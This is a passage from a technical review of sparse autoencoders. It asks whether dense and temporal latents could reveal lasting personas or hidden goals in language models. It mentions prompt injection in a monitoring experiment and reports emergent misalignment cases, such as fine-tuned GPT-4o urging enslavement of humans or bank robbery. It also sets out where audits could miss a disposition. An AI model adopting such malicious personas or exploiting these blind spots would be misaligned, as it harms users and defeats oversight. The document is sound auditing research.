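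The shares above imply that layer 25 has a little over 100 dense latents. Giving each its own dimension would use only about 5% of the model's 2,304 dimensions, and giving each antipodal pair one dimension would use about half that. This is consistent with the model reserving dimensions for a limited number of dense signals, but the study did not test whether sparse features avoid the same directions.

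### From position to prediction

The classes appear at different depths. Latents for sentence and paragraph position are most common before layer 10, while those for position in the whole text occur in all layers. Meaningful-word latents are mostly in the first few layers. Context-binding latents are in the middle layers, and the next-letter latents are dense only in the final layer. The share of dense latents is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers.

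Sun and colleagues also compared the subspaces of dense latents across layers, this time counting only latents active on more than 20% of tokens. Layers 0 to 4 largely share one subspace and layers 10 to 22 share another, while the last few layers differ from both. Randomly chosen sparse latents showed almost no overlap between layers. A model could thus keep a dense signal in much the same directions for about half its depth. A lasting disposition that influences which concepts the model processes, rather than the spelling of the next token, would most plausibly be in the subspace shared by layers 10 to 22.

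### Context-binding latents

Context-binding latents come closest to a lasting state. They stay active over long runs of consecutive tokens, and the active latent in a pair often switches when the subject changes. In one text, a latent in layer 12 was active on facts about a casino, and its opposite was active on the search for a buyer. In another text, one of these two latents was active on healthcare and the other on a press conference.

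To test whether these directions affect what the model writes, Sun and colleagues had it continue the opening of a text, at least 400 tokens long, first without steering and then while steering towards each latent of the pair. Before steering, they removed the pair's existing signal, and they set the strength to twice the latent's earlier activation in that text. Another language model compared each continuation with the passages on which each latent had been active, and judged which latent's passages it resembled more, or marked the result as unclear.

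The researchers counted how often steering changed the verdict in the expected direction, out of all the cases where it changed the verdict. For one pair in layer 13, the figure was 81.5%. It should be around 50% if steering had no consistent effect.

They then examined 11 high-scoring pairs from layers 12 to 17 more closely. The judge called 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the comparison passages came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Steering towards a latent therefore brought up what it had stood for in that text, but not in others.

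The direction may work like a variable in a computer program, which can hold a different value each time the program runs. The model might use one side of the line for the current subject and the other side for a competing subject. Alternatively, the latent might have a fixed meaning that is too abstract for the judge to recognise. The steering test cannot fully distinguish between these explanations, because a continuation about casinos will rarely resemble a passage about healthcare even if both share some abstract property.

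Ordinary labelling does not work well for latents whose meaning changes between documents, because it relies on what passages from many documents have in common. If a latent stands for a casino in one document and healthcare in the next, the passages may have nothing in common except that each is about something specific.

When a language model labeled one of the layer 12 latents, it produced labels such as "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music" from five passages of a single text, and labels such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts" from five passages of different texts. The single-text labels may not be right, since any explanation based on one text can fit that text too closely, but the steering results give them some support.

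A disposition stored this way would be easy to overlook. Suppose a model used one direction for the traits of whichever character is speaking, and the rest of the context determined which traits those were. An auditor who labeled the direction using many conversations might call it "statements by a speaker" and miss that it stood for hostility in one of them. To notice this, the auditor would have to compare passages within that conversation, or steer along the direction there and observe what changes. No experiment has shown that models store traits like this. The latents that Sun and colleagues found also switch within a document, so they last for a passage rather than a whole conversation.

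### What the classification leaves out

Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy combinations of sparse features rather than true dense features, but they have no reliable way to tell the two apart. Other latents may mix several dense features. For example, latents that correlate with distance from the last full stop also tend to correlate with distance from the last line break.

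None of the six tests could have identified a persona or a goal, because none compared texts that differ in a character's traits or aims. The tests used positions, word classes, spelling, subjects and properties of the model's weights. The absence of a persona class is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

Gemma 2 2B is a base model, and its SAEs were trained on general text, where the Assistant rarely appears. By the arithmetic in the previous section, an Assistant latent in them would probably be sparse. A more general axis of character could still be dense, since Lu and colleagues found nearly the same persona components in the base version of Gemma 2 27B as in the chat version. A simple test would be to compare those components with the unexplained dense latents of the same model.

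### Larger models

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Joshua Batson examined the ten densest features in a 30-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production chatbot, and found plausible interpretations for six. Most of the six concerned tokens or grammar, such as commas, line breaks and places where a sentence might end. Chen and Batson suspect that all ten have some interpretable role, because training could have split each one into many rarer features but did not. They present the work as preliminary.

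Their dictionary was a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts what the model's feed-forward layers add to the residual stream instead of copying the residual stream. This may be why they found no antipodal pairs. The two features with the most nearly opposite meanings, for places where a sentence is likely and unlikely to end, had a similarity of only −0.14. A transcoder also does not have to reproduce what attention adds, so it could miss a lasting signal that attention brings in from earlier tokens, as attention seems to do with personas.

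Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models with up to 70 billion parameters. They found a problem with how SAEs treat very strong signals, though they did not repeat the classification. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. These tokens serve as attention sinks, places for attention to go. The values are so large that the first principal component accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in these models' middle layers.

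In half of the dictionaries, no single latent clearly represented the signal, though a signal this strong might be expected to get one. Instead, several partly aligned latents reproduced it together. For example, two latents that each point 60 degrees away from the signal, on opposite sides, add up to exactly the right vector if both have an activation of 1, because their sideways parts cancel. A TopK SAE limits only how many latents are active, so when it has slots to spare, this solution is as good as a single aligned latent. An L1 penalty would be twice as large for the pair as for the single latent.

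Each training run found a different set of such latents. They made up about 1% of the dictionary, but they dominated the ranking of latents by how much setting each one to zero worsens the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no counterpart in another run. Much of their apparent importance arose because setting one to zero broke the cancellation. Adding an L1 penalty raised the share of top latents with a counterpart in another run from 6% to 95%, and barely changed the number of active latents or the reconstruction quality.

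The two Gemma 2 models were the least affected. At least 80% of the 2B model's most important latents recurred between runs, so it may have been a favourable choice for classifying dense latents. In other model families, an auditor who starts with the most influential latents might be looking mostly at ones that would not recur in another training run.

### Should training remove dense latents?

Many researchers have regarded dense latents as a defect. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to remove them in 2025, in a note called *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*. They point out that the usual penalty on the number of active latents depends only on the average density. If p_i is the density of latent i, the average penalty is

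λ Σ p_i

so one latent that is active on half of all tokens costs as much as 50 latents that are active on 1% each. They added a term that grows with the square of the density:

λ Σ (p_i + p_i²/p₀)

The constant p₀ sets the density at which the extra term becomes important. If p₀ is 10%, the extra term raises the penalty on a latent active on 1% of tokens by a tenth, and makes the penalty on a latent active on 50% of tokens six times as high.

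In SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty almost eliminated latents with a density above 10%. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty at the same sparsity, but still compared well with TopK.

Interpretability was measured by having a language model describe each latent from examples, then use the description to predict the latent's activation on other text. The new penalty did not clearly improve the average score over all latents. It tended to improve the score when each latent was weighted by its density, so that an uninterpretable dense latent counted for more. However, another design, the Gated SAE, scored best when few latents were active.

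This score favours latents that have one meaning across all documents. A context-binding latent would score poorly even if the model relies on its direction, so removing such latents could raise the score while making the dictionary less faithful to the model.

Smith and colleagues shared some of these doubts. They had not tested the SAEs on steering or probing, and they thought that dense latents might represent meaningful directions not yet interpreted. They also worried that the penalty might only split a dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to understand. Such a split does lower the penalty. With p₀ at 10%, a latent that is active on 50% of tokens incurs a penalty of 3λ, while ten latents that each cover a different tenth of those tokens incur 0.75λ in total. Under the standard penalty, the total is 0.5λ in both cases.

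Sun and colleagues argue against such penalties because their ablation experiment suggests that the underlying signals are themselves dense. They would prefer SAEs that reserve some capacity for a dense subspace. Their evidence that the signals exist is stronger than their evidence that ordinary dense latents describe them well. A penalty may therefore remove some noise, but it also prevents the SAE from learning an accurate dense latent where the model has a dense feature.

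In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for the base and chat versions of all Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and trained these SAEs with an additional penalty on high-frequency latents. They adapted the chat SAEs to the models' own replies, which should help with features specific to the Assistant. But under the illustrative densities in the previous section, the latent that represents the default Assistant with the smallest sparsity penalty would be active on 43% of tokens. With p₀ at 10%, the formula above would make that latent's penalty more than five times as large. An auditor who finds no dense Assistant latent in such a dictionary may be observing the effect of the additional penalty rather than a property of the model.

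### What SAEs leave unreconstructed

A signal without a latent may still be in the reconstruction error, which can be larger than the percentage of variance explained suggests. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B that explained 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along the first principal component, and the SAEs failed to explain 33% of the rest. In this model, an SAE could miss a disposition responsible for 1% of the variance outside that component, and the total variance explained would fall by only about a thousandth of a percentage point.

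The size of this distortion varies among public SAEs. For Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside the first principal component is typically about twice the overall unexplained share. For the original Gemma Scope, the two are nearly equal. For Qwen Scope, a collection for Alibaba's models, the share outside the first component is about 99 times the overall share. That difference almost disappears when the test excludes tokens with extreme activations, as the developers did in training.

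Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what the error contains, using about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The linear regression mentioned in the previous section predicted about half of the error vector overall. The predicted error pointed in a clearly different direction from the activation itself, so SAEs were not just making every activation too small. They infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces.

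A weak, persistent disposition below an SAE's threshold would contribute to this linear part, but so would a rare feature with no latent yet. The linear part shrinks as SAEs grow wider, which suggests that much of it consists of ordinary features that a larger dictionary can learn. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) support this reading in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. Their SAEs for Gemma 2 models, trained only on medical text, had better reconstruction and more interpretable latents than SAEs trained on broad data. A large error alone is therefore not evidence of dense features.

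The nonlinear part of the error, which the regression cannot predict, stays roughly constant in the middle layers as the dictionary grows, provided that the number of active latents stays the same. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part separately, the one for the nonlinear part reconstructed its data less well and had less interpretable latents. A better method of choosing which latents to activate reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Both parts affect the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

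The reconstruction error can also contain information that matters for safety. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes to detect harmful requests in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A probe trained on the original activations was almost perfect, even on new datasets and new ways of disguising the request. Training it on SAE reconstructions instead lowered its AUC by 0.002 on familiar kinds of request and by 0.048 on new ones. Adapting the SAE to chats reduced the second loss to 0.039. The probes detected a property of the request rather than a disposition of the model, but SAE reconstructions could lose information about dispositions in the same way.

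Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense channel to the SAE so that dense signals can bypass the dictionary. Delisle and Tan tested a version with a single direction, removing the first principal component before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error in the remaining variance by 34% in Qwen 2.5 7B and by between 1% and 5% in the other models. A channel with a few dozen directions could preserve a dense persona signal in the same way, but the SAE would have no latent for it, so an auditor would have to interpret the channel separately.

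## Dictionaries that look at more than one token

A standard SAE computes its latents from one activation vector at a time, and nothing in its training encourages a latent to stay active from one token to the next. Four newer methods use several tokens at once and represent topics, events and changes of speaker more clearly than standard SAEs do. Whether they could also reveal a lasting goal depends on how each method separates persistent information from local information.

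### Why a standard SAE ignores time

The loss of a standard SAE is a sum over tokens:

Σ_t ( ‖x_t − x̂_t‖² + λ S(f_t) )

Shuffling the tokens leaves this sum unchanged, and researchers commonly shuffle them before training. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, restate this in terms of probability. Minimising the loss amounts to finding the most probable latents under a prior, which is an assumption about which latents are likely before any data come in. Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product:

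P(f_1, …, f_T) ∝ exp(−λS(f_1)) × … × exp(−λS(f_T))

Under this prior, the latents at different tokens are independent, and activations late in a text need no more latents than activations at the start.

Real activations fit neither assumption. Lubana and colleagues found that in two language models, the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew steadily with position in the text. Up to 80% of an activation's variance lay in the space spanned by the 500 activations before it. Some of that overlap would occur by chance, because 500 random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space would capture about 22% of an unrelated vector's squared length, but most of it reflects real dependence on context.

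They also prove that an SAE with a fixed number of active latents per token can represent a smooth change as abrupt switches between latents. If activations near some point vary along at least as many dimensions as the SAE has active latents, an accurate SAE must use different sets of latents for some neighbouring points. A persona that drifted slowly could then appear as a series of unrelated latents switching on and off.

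An SAE with an independence prior can still learn latents that stay active over many tokens, because each activation already contains information that attention brought in from earlier tokens. For example, the context-binding latents in Gemma 2 2B stay active over long passages, although their SAE was trained on single tokens. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured how common such persistence is. After a latent became active, they tracked how much of the rise in the activation along its direction remained some number of tokens later. A value of 1 means that all of the rise remained, and 0 means that the activation had returned to its average.

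For comparison, they built shuffled documents by joining sentences from different sources, which keeps each sentence coherent but removes any lasting subject. In natural documents, the signal faded slowly and was still above zero after 512 tokens. The fitted curves imply that it fell roughly sevenfold between the first token and the 512th, compared with more than 200-fold in the shuffled documents. Much of what persists along SAE directions therefore comes from the document as a whole.

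In another test, Luo and colleagues let each latent's past activation contribute to the current reconstruction with a fitted weight. Activations from one token earlier removed between 0.4% and 0.9% of the reconstruction error, and activations from shuffled documents removed none. The effect is real but very small, which suggests that a standard SAE already captures nearly everything its own recent activations could add along the same directions. The SAE mainly lacks a way to tell lasting latents from brief ones.

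### Separating the predictable from the new

Temporal Feature Analysis, the method that Lubana and colleagues propose, divides each activation into a part that resembles earlier activations and a part that is new:

x̂_t = D(p_t + n_t)

Both parts use the same dictionary D. A single attention layer computes p_t as a weighted mixture of the encoded earlier tokens, using the current activation to choose the weights. An ordinary sparse encoder then computes n_t from whatever p_t leaves over. Training minimises

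Σ_t ( ‖x_t − D(p_t + n_t)‖² + λ S(n_t) )

The sparsity penalty applies only to the new part. The predictable part can use any number of dictionary entries, so a signal present on every token can be represented without adding to the penalty. The method still assumes independence over time, but only for the new part. The predictable part resembles the small dense channel that Engels and colleagues suggested adding to SAEs, except that its contents come from the context.

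On Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed activations about as accurately as standard SAEs. The predictable part made up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction by length but alone explained only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the new part explained about 65%. Much of the predictable part must therefore be nearly the same on every token. A constant offset, the most predictable kind of signal, probably accounts for much of that length.

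Lubana and colleagues checked what the two parts contain by splitting the activations of each text into a slowly changing half and a quickly changing half with equal energy. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half. Standard SAEs scored about 0.36 and 0.54, so their latents followed the fast changes more closely than the slow ones.

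The slow signal often corresponded to events in a story. In 50 synthetic stories with clear breaks between events, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more alike if the tokens belonged to the same event. Standard SAE latents showed little of this pattern. Before comparing the codes, however, the researchers subtracted their mean to remove information shared by the whole text, which would have removed a trait that stayed constant throughout, such as a narrator's bitterness.

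A test on chats is more relevant to personas. Lubana and colleagues applied dictionaries trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B to the chat version as it read the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations. In a two-dimensional map of the results, only the predictable part clearly separated the user's tokens from the Assistant's. This separation could reflect a representation of who is speaking or of position in the text. The two were closely tied because most of the excerpts contained a single user message followed by a single reply, and the map also shows a smooth progression from early tokens to late ones.

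There is limited evidence that the model uses the information in the predictable part. In one experiment, the model read a random walk through an invented network of nine words and learned which words could follow which. The researchers used the predictable code to edit the final activation and move the model to another word in the network. Its predictions changed as expected for four of the nine words. No other code they tried allowed such edits.

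The main drawback for an auditor is that the predictable part uses many latents at once. Luo and colleagues trained the method themselves and found that about 3,700 of the 16,384 entries in Gemma's combined code were active on each token, compared with about 20 in a standard SAE. The readable labels that Lubana and colleagues present, such as "optimism" and "manipulation", are for latents in the new part. A probe could find a persona held in the predictable part, but an auditor would not find it by reading labels.

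Training can also go wrong because the two parts compete to explain the same activations. In Meta's Llama models, the new part often came to dominate late in training, until the researchers changed its sparsity rule. In a deep layer of Llama, the predictable part never became dominant. Lubana and colleagues think this may be a property of the model, which needs less context once it has to choose the next token.

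### Rewarding agreement between neighbouring tokens

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) keeps the standard encoder and changes the loss. It reserves 20% of the latents for high-level content, assuming that meaning stays much the same across a text while grammar changes from word to word. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the high-level latents are trained to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and the other latents fill in the detail.

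An additional term rewards high-level latents that agree on adjacent tokens. Each training batch contains pairs of adjacent tokens from N places in the data. If z_i and y_i are the high-level latents for the two tokens of pair i, and s is the cosine similarity, the term is

−(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp s(z_i, y_i) / Σ_j exp s(z_i, y_j) ]

plus the same expression with the two tokens exchanged. It is small when each token resembles its own neighbour more than it resembles tokens from elsewhere. Comparing tokens with those from other texts prevents a trivial solution in which the high-level latents are the same everywhere.

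For the same reason, the loss penalizes high-level latents for representing a disposition that is present in all of the training data. Suppose that each text has its own high-level latent, with a value of 1 on both tokens. The similarity is then 1 within a pair and 0 between pairs. If another latent has the value 1 in every text, the similarity within a pair stays at 1, but the similarity between pairs rises to ½. In a large batch, this raises each of the two expressions by nearly ½. Training would therefore tend to move such a signal out of the high-level latents, even though it is completely steady. The loss does reward a latent for representing a persona that differs between texts.

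Bhalla and colleagues trained their SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and on Pythia 160M, a much smaller research model. Their SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as standard designs did, and the automatic labels in Gemma scored about as well too. Probes limited to a few latents were clearly better than probes on standard SAEs at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from. They lost little accuracy at identifying parts of speech.

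The choice of tokens to compare affects what the latents learn. When the researchers paired each token with a random one from the preceding 25 or so, instead of the one just before it, accuracy at identifying the source question rose by 11 percentage points and accuracy on parts of speech fell by 10. Accuracy on the subject barely changed. A longer range might favour latents that stay active for a whole conversation, but the researchers did not test this.

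Across 30 latents, steering with the high-level latents also changed the content of the model's text with less loss of coherence than steering with latents from standard SAEs. At high strengths, the standard latents often made the model repeat single words. Steering adds a direction at every token, so it suits latents that are normally active over many tokens in a row.

In a second application, Bhalla and colleagues compared preferred and rejected replies in a dataset Anthropic published for training models to be helpful and harmless. As expected, some latents that were more active on rejected replies concerned crime or violence. Others, such as one for formal language, reflected a difference in length, with rejected replies averaging 49 tokens and preferred ones 38. Training on such data could teach a model to give short, evasive answers. However, the latents described the text that might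 instil this tendency, not the tendency itself in a trained model.

It is less certain that the reserved latents are the lasting ones. In Pythia, Bhalla and colleagues found that high-level latents changed less abruptly between tokens than the others, with scores of 0.09 and 0.17 (lower is smoother). Luo and colleagues trained the same design and found the opposite order, with 0.18 for the high-level latents and 0.11 for the rest. The results for Gemma agreed. Luo and colleagues also found no clear difference between the two groups of latents in how long the signal along their directions persisted after a latent became active.

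### Learning how long each latent lasts

Luo and colleagues avoid deciding in advance which latents should last. In their Persistent SAE, an encoder computes a sparse activation a_t for the current token, and each latent then updates a running state:

h_t = λ h_{t−1} + (1 − λ) a_t

The decoder reconstructs the activation from h_t instead of a_t. λ is a number between 0 and 0.999, learned separately for each latent and unrelated to the sparsity penalty. The state follows the current token when λ is close to 0 and averages over many tokens when λ is close to 1.

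If λ = 0.99 and a latent is active once, with a value of 1, its state rises to 0.01 and then shrinks by 1% per token. Half of it remains after 69 tokens, 37% after 100 and 3% after 350, so a single activation has a long but faint effect. If the latent instead stays active at 1, its state reaches 0.5 after 69 tokens and 0.9 after about 230.

This rule lets a latent represent a lasting signal without being active on every token, because the limit on active latents applies to a_t and not to h_t. With λ = 0.99, a latent with an activation of 10 on every tenth token has a state that settles between 0.96 and 1.05. It represents an almost constant signal with a tenth of the slots that a standard latent would need. The latents that Luo and colleagues trained show some signs of this pattern. The slower ones were active at punctuation and conjunctions more often than the frequency of those tokens would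 predict, and their activations fluctuated more than those of standard SAEs, although their states were smooth.

Most latents learned a fast decay. In Pythia 160M the median λ was about 0.13, and 95% of latents were below about 0.44, at which 99% of a signal is gone within six tokens. Larger models had slower latents, with a median λ of 0.34 in Pythia 12B, the largest Pythia model. The highest λ among the paper's examples of slow latents in Gemma 2 2B is 0.918, which halves the state every eight tokens. Training used sequences of only 256 tokens and set every state to zero at the start of each, so a very slow latent's state would have taken much of the sequence to build up.

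The examples suggest that slow latents mostly track topics. In Gemma, these topics include cosmology, ethnic conflict and alpine meadow microbes, and one slow latent tracks self-acceptance and emotional support. Fast latents respond to things like the phrase "all of" or the word "In" at the start of a sentence.

Automatic labels scored lower for slow latents. In Gemma, labels for the slowest 1% of latents scored 0.79 and those for the fastest half scored 0.89; in Pythia, the scores were 0.84 and 0.93. These scores depend on predicting activations at particular tokens, which is a poor test of a latent whose meaning lies in its accumulated state. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean the latent is hard to understand.

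To test the states directly, the researchers joined exam questions from different subjects and trained probes to identify the current subject at each token. They also tried a much simpler alternative, averaging a trained standard SAE's activations over time with a fixed λ. The table gives their results for Gemma. The probes used either all of the latents or 1% of them, chosen as the slowest in the Persistent SAE and at random in the other two.

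| Dictionary | Variance explained | AUC with 1% of latents | AUC with all latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 73% | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Standard SAE, averaged afterwards with λ = 0.9 | 25% | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Persistent SAE | 73% | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The averaged standard SAE tracked the subject best when all latents were available. Its latents already contained the information, but it was spread over thousands of them and hard to see at a single token. The Persistent SAE collects most of this information in 164 latents and identifies them without labels. An auditor with labelled examples may therefore do better by averaging a standard SAE's latents, but the Persistent SAE gives an auditor who doesn't know what to look for a much shorter list of latents to read.

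The final experiment concerned prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Luo and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B, acting as an outside monitor, read records of a Llama 3.3 70B agent at work. They used only failed attacks, so that the monitor could not detect an attack from a harmful action by the agent. They trained a probe to detect the injection at the last token of the suspicious text, then applied it up to 350 tokens later.

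Fast latents and standard SAEs were most accurate at the moment of the injection, but their accuracy fell towards chance as the text continued. Slow latents kept a clearer signal. Their state can have carried little of this signal as far as 350 tokens, since at a λ of 0.918 only 1% remains after 54 tokens. Unless some latents were much slower than the published examples, most of the signal at 350 tokens must have come from the same latents becoming active again in response to traces of the injection in Gemma's own activations. Luo and colleagues also suggest that renewed activation contributes.

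Since the probe was trained only on the moment of the injection, the test measures whether a representation keeps the same form on later tokens. A probe trained on those later tokens might have found the information in the standard latents too. Adding the direction derived from the slow latents to Gemma's activations made the model more likely to report an injection, whereas directions from standard SAEs had little effect or made it less likely. This changed only the monitor's answer, and the paper states that it does not establish any effect on what the original agent did.

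### Averaging a whole turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, change only the input. They average the activations over all the tokens of one turn in a conversation and train an ordinary SAE to reconstruct that average:

x̄ = (1/T) Σ_t x_t

L = ‖x̄ − x̂(x̄)‖²

Here T is the number of tokens in the turn and x̂(x̄) is the SAE's reconstruction. Details that vary from word to word largely cancel in the average, while anything present throughout the turn remains at full strength. Persona vectors are computed from the same kind of average, so there is good reason to expect x̄ to contain persona information.

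They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B as it read other models' replies in a large collection of real chats. In a nested version, they trained half of the latents to reconstruct activations averaged over a turn, and the whole dictionary to reconstruct the activations at single tokens. The errors below are fractions of the average squared length of the input.

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
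|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The turn-averaged SAE is useless for single tokens, where its error is higher than the 1 that an output of zero would give. The per-token SAE reconstructs the averages badly, but its latents may still carry information about the turn, since an average of many activations is an unusual input for an encoder trained on single ones. Encoding each token separately and averaging the reconstructions would cancel some of the errors, but it would require many more latents, and the list of everything active in a long reply is hard to read.

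To compare how well different latents describe a turn, Der and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarise 2,000 turns under 24 headings, including topic, tone, certainty, intent and the role the assistant was playing. For each turn, the model then chose which of two lists of latent labels covered the summary more completely. It chose the list from the turn-averaged latents in 87.9% of comparisons on average.

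Turn-averaged latents did less well when the judge had to pick the right text out of ten from the labels alone. The judge succeeded 73.9% of the time with them and 95.0% with the per-token latents that peaked highest. An unusual word is a good clue to which text a list of labels describes, and averaging removes such clues.

The size of the advantage in coverage depends on the judging procedure. Turn-averaged latents won between 63% and 83% of comparisons under three versions of the procedure and 49% under a fourth, which Der and colleagues consider unreliable. The labelling prompts also differed. The labelling model saw whole turns for turn-averaged latents, but individual tokens marked in the text for per-token latents, which may have encouraged narrower labels for the per-token latents. A measure that used no judge, based on the similarity between labels and summaries, also favoured turn-averaged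 latents, but by a smaller margin (0.663 to 0.647 for the better per-token list).

One reply in the collection claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged latents for this reply included one for confidently stating incorrect mathematical facts, while the per-token latents concerned only digits and arithmetic. Giving wrong answers confidently is closer to a behavioural tendency than to a topic. But the researchers chose this example by hand for the contrast, and a latent for wrong answers does not necessarily mean that the model represents them as wrong.

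In an appendix, Der and colleagues applied the SAEs to personas. They used system prompts to make Qwen evil, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts, and other prompts to suppress each trait. They then ranked latents by the ratio of their average activations in the two sets of replies. They did the same for 240 traits from the work on the Assistant Axis.

Both kinds of SAE produced relevant latents. For "evil", the top turn-averaged latent was labelled as dismissive and insulting speech and was 326 times as active with the trait as without it. The top per-token latent, labelled as jailbroken personas giving harmful instructions, was 203 times as active. Other results were less convincing. The top turn-averaged latent for inventing facts was labelled as declining to predict uncertain events, nearly the opposite behaviour. The researchers did not quantitatively compare the two kinds of SAE,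 so this appendix gives no reason to think that per-token SAEs miss personas that turn-averaged ones find.

The procedure also excluded latents with a density above 20%, to remove generic ones. This is reasonable when looking for a trait that a prompt has just induced, but it would also discard a latent for a trait that appears in most replies in the collection.

The decoder bias can still absorb a signal that is the same in every training turn, and the SAEs compared above were trained only on the Assistant's turns. In a separate test on a late layer, an SAE trained only on replies had an error of 0.088 on replies and 0.272 on user messages. Training on both reduced the error on user messages to 0.101. This is consistent with the bias holding something specific to the Assistant, but the unfamiliar content of user messages would have a similar effect.

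Averaging also hides states that appear only briefly. A signal of 10 on two tokens of a 200-token reply adds only 0.1 to the average. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, some of the most informative emotion readings were at the colon just before the reply, and an average over the reply might dilute them or leave them out. Der and colleagues acknowledge that models sometimes concentrate information at particular tokens, such as full stops, and leave the effect on their method to future work.

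Averaging over shorter spans would dilute a brief signal less. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trains SAEs on activations averaged over chunks of text of varying length. But it processes neighbouring chunks separately, so tokens in one chunk can't attend to tokens in another. If a system prompt in one chunk established a persona, the next chunk's activations could reflect that persona only to the extent that the chunk's own wording showed it.

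### From lasting topics to lasting goals

The losses suggest where each of the four methods would put three kinds of disposition, but these are only predictions, because no experiment has compared the methods on the same disposition.

| Method | Steady within a conversation, different between conversations | The same in all training text | Active at only a few tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Feature Analysis | Predictable part, without a readable latent | Predictable part or bias | New part at first |
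| Temporal SAE | High-level latent | Bias, or outside the high-level latents | Ordinary latent |
| Persistent SAE | Slow latent | Mostly bias | Slow latent if it helps to reconstruct later tokens, otherwise a fast one |
| Turn-averaged SAE | Latent for the turn | Bias | Weakened by averaging |

All four methods should help most with a disposition that is steady within a conversation but differs between conversations. A prompted persona is the clearest case. In a standard SAE, the persona's signal may be too weak at any single token to activate a latent, or it may be split among many latents. Combining evidence from several tokens helps with both problems.

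If a persona is active only while the model writes, as the experiments on Qwen 3 32B suggest, averaging over turns has a further advantage, because the spans begin and end where the persona does. A Persistent SAE with λ = 0.99 would still hold half of the persona's state 69 tokens into the user's next message, which would make the reconstruction there worse. Training would then favour a smaller λ, or representing the persona with latents that activate anew in each reply.

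A harder problem is that duration does not distinguish a goal from a topic. A conversation's subject, language and genre, and the user's mood, can last as long as a persona, and they usually affect the next word more. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from exam subjects, story events and writing styles. Slow latents would give an auditor a shorter list to read, but the auditor might mistake a goal on that list for the topic that accompanied it. For example, if a model sought influence mainly in conversations about business, a slow latent could represent business, influence-seeking or a mixture of the two.

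Telling a feature that tracks the model's goal from one that tracks the topic requires conversations that share a topic but differ in goal. Prompting can produce such conversations when the goal belongs to a persona the model adopts on request. This is harder when the goal comes from training, because the model may have it in every conversation. In that case, the comparison has to come from a second model without the goal, or from a dictionary trained before the model acquired it.

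## Direct tests on trained-in traits and hidden goals

Researchers who trained a disposition into a model and then searched for it with a sparse dictionary usually found related latents. They got the best results by comparing the model with a version that lacked the disposition, or by using a dictionary whose training data rarely contained the relevant concept. An auditor who has only a finished model and an SAE trained on its chats has neither advantage.

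### Emergent misalignment

Most of this evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned (trained further on a small, specialised dataset) to behave badly in one narrow way starts to behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when a model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code began to argue for enslaving humans. It is a convenient test case because the new disposition affects replies on many subjects and researchers can fine-tune a second copy on good examples for comparison.

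Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with bad advice. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it malicious on unrelated subjects. After training on incorrect car advice, for example, it told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Fine-tuning on correct answers had no such effect.

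To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, 64 of which are active on each token. They had trained it on pre-training documents, using activations from the middle layer of the base version of GPT-4o. They ran the original chat model and the fine-tuned ones on the same 44 prompts, averaged each latent's activation over all tokens outside the system prompt, and ranked the latents by how much this average had risen after fine-tuning. They then steered with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

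The most effective latent, which they call the toxic persona latent, was tenth in the ranking. In pre-training documents, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model reply like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The rise in the latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, and its activation on a single prompt was enough to classify a model accurately.

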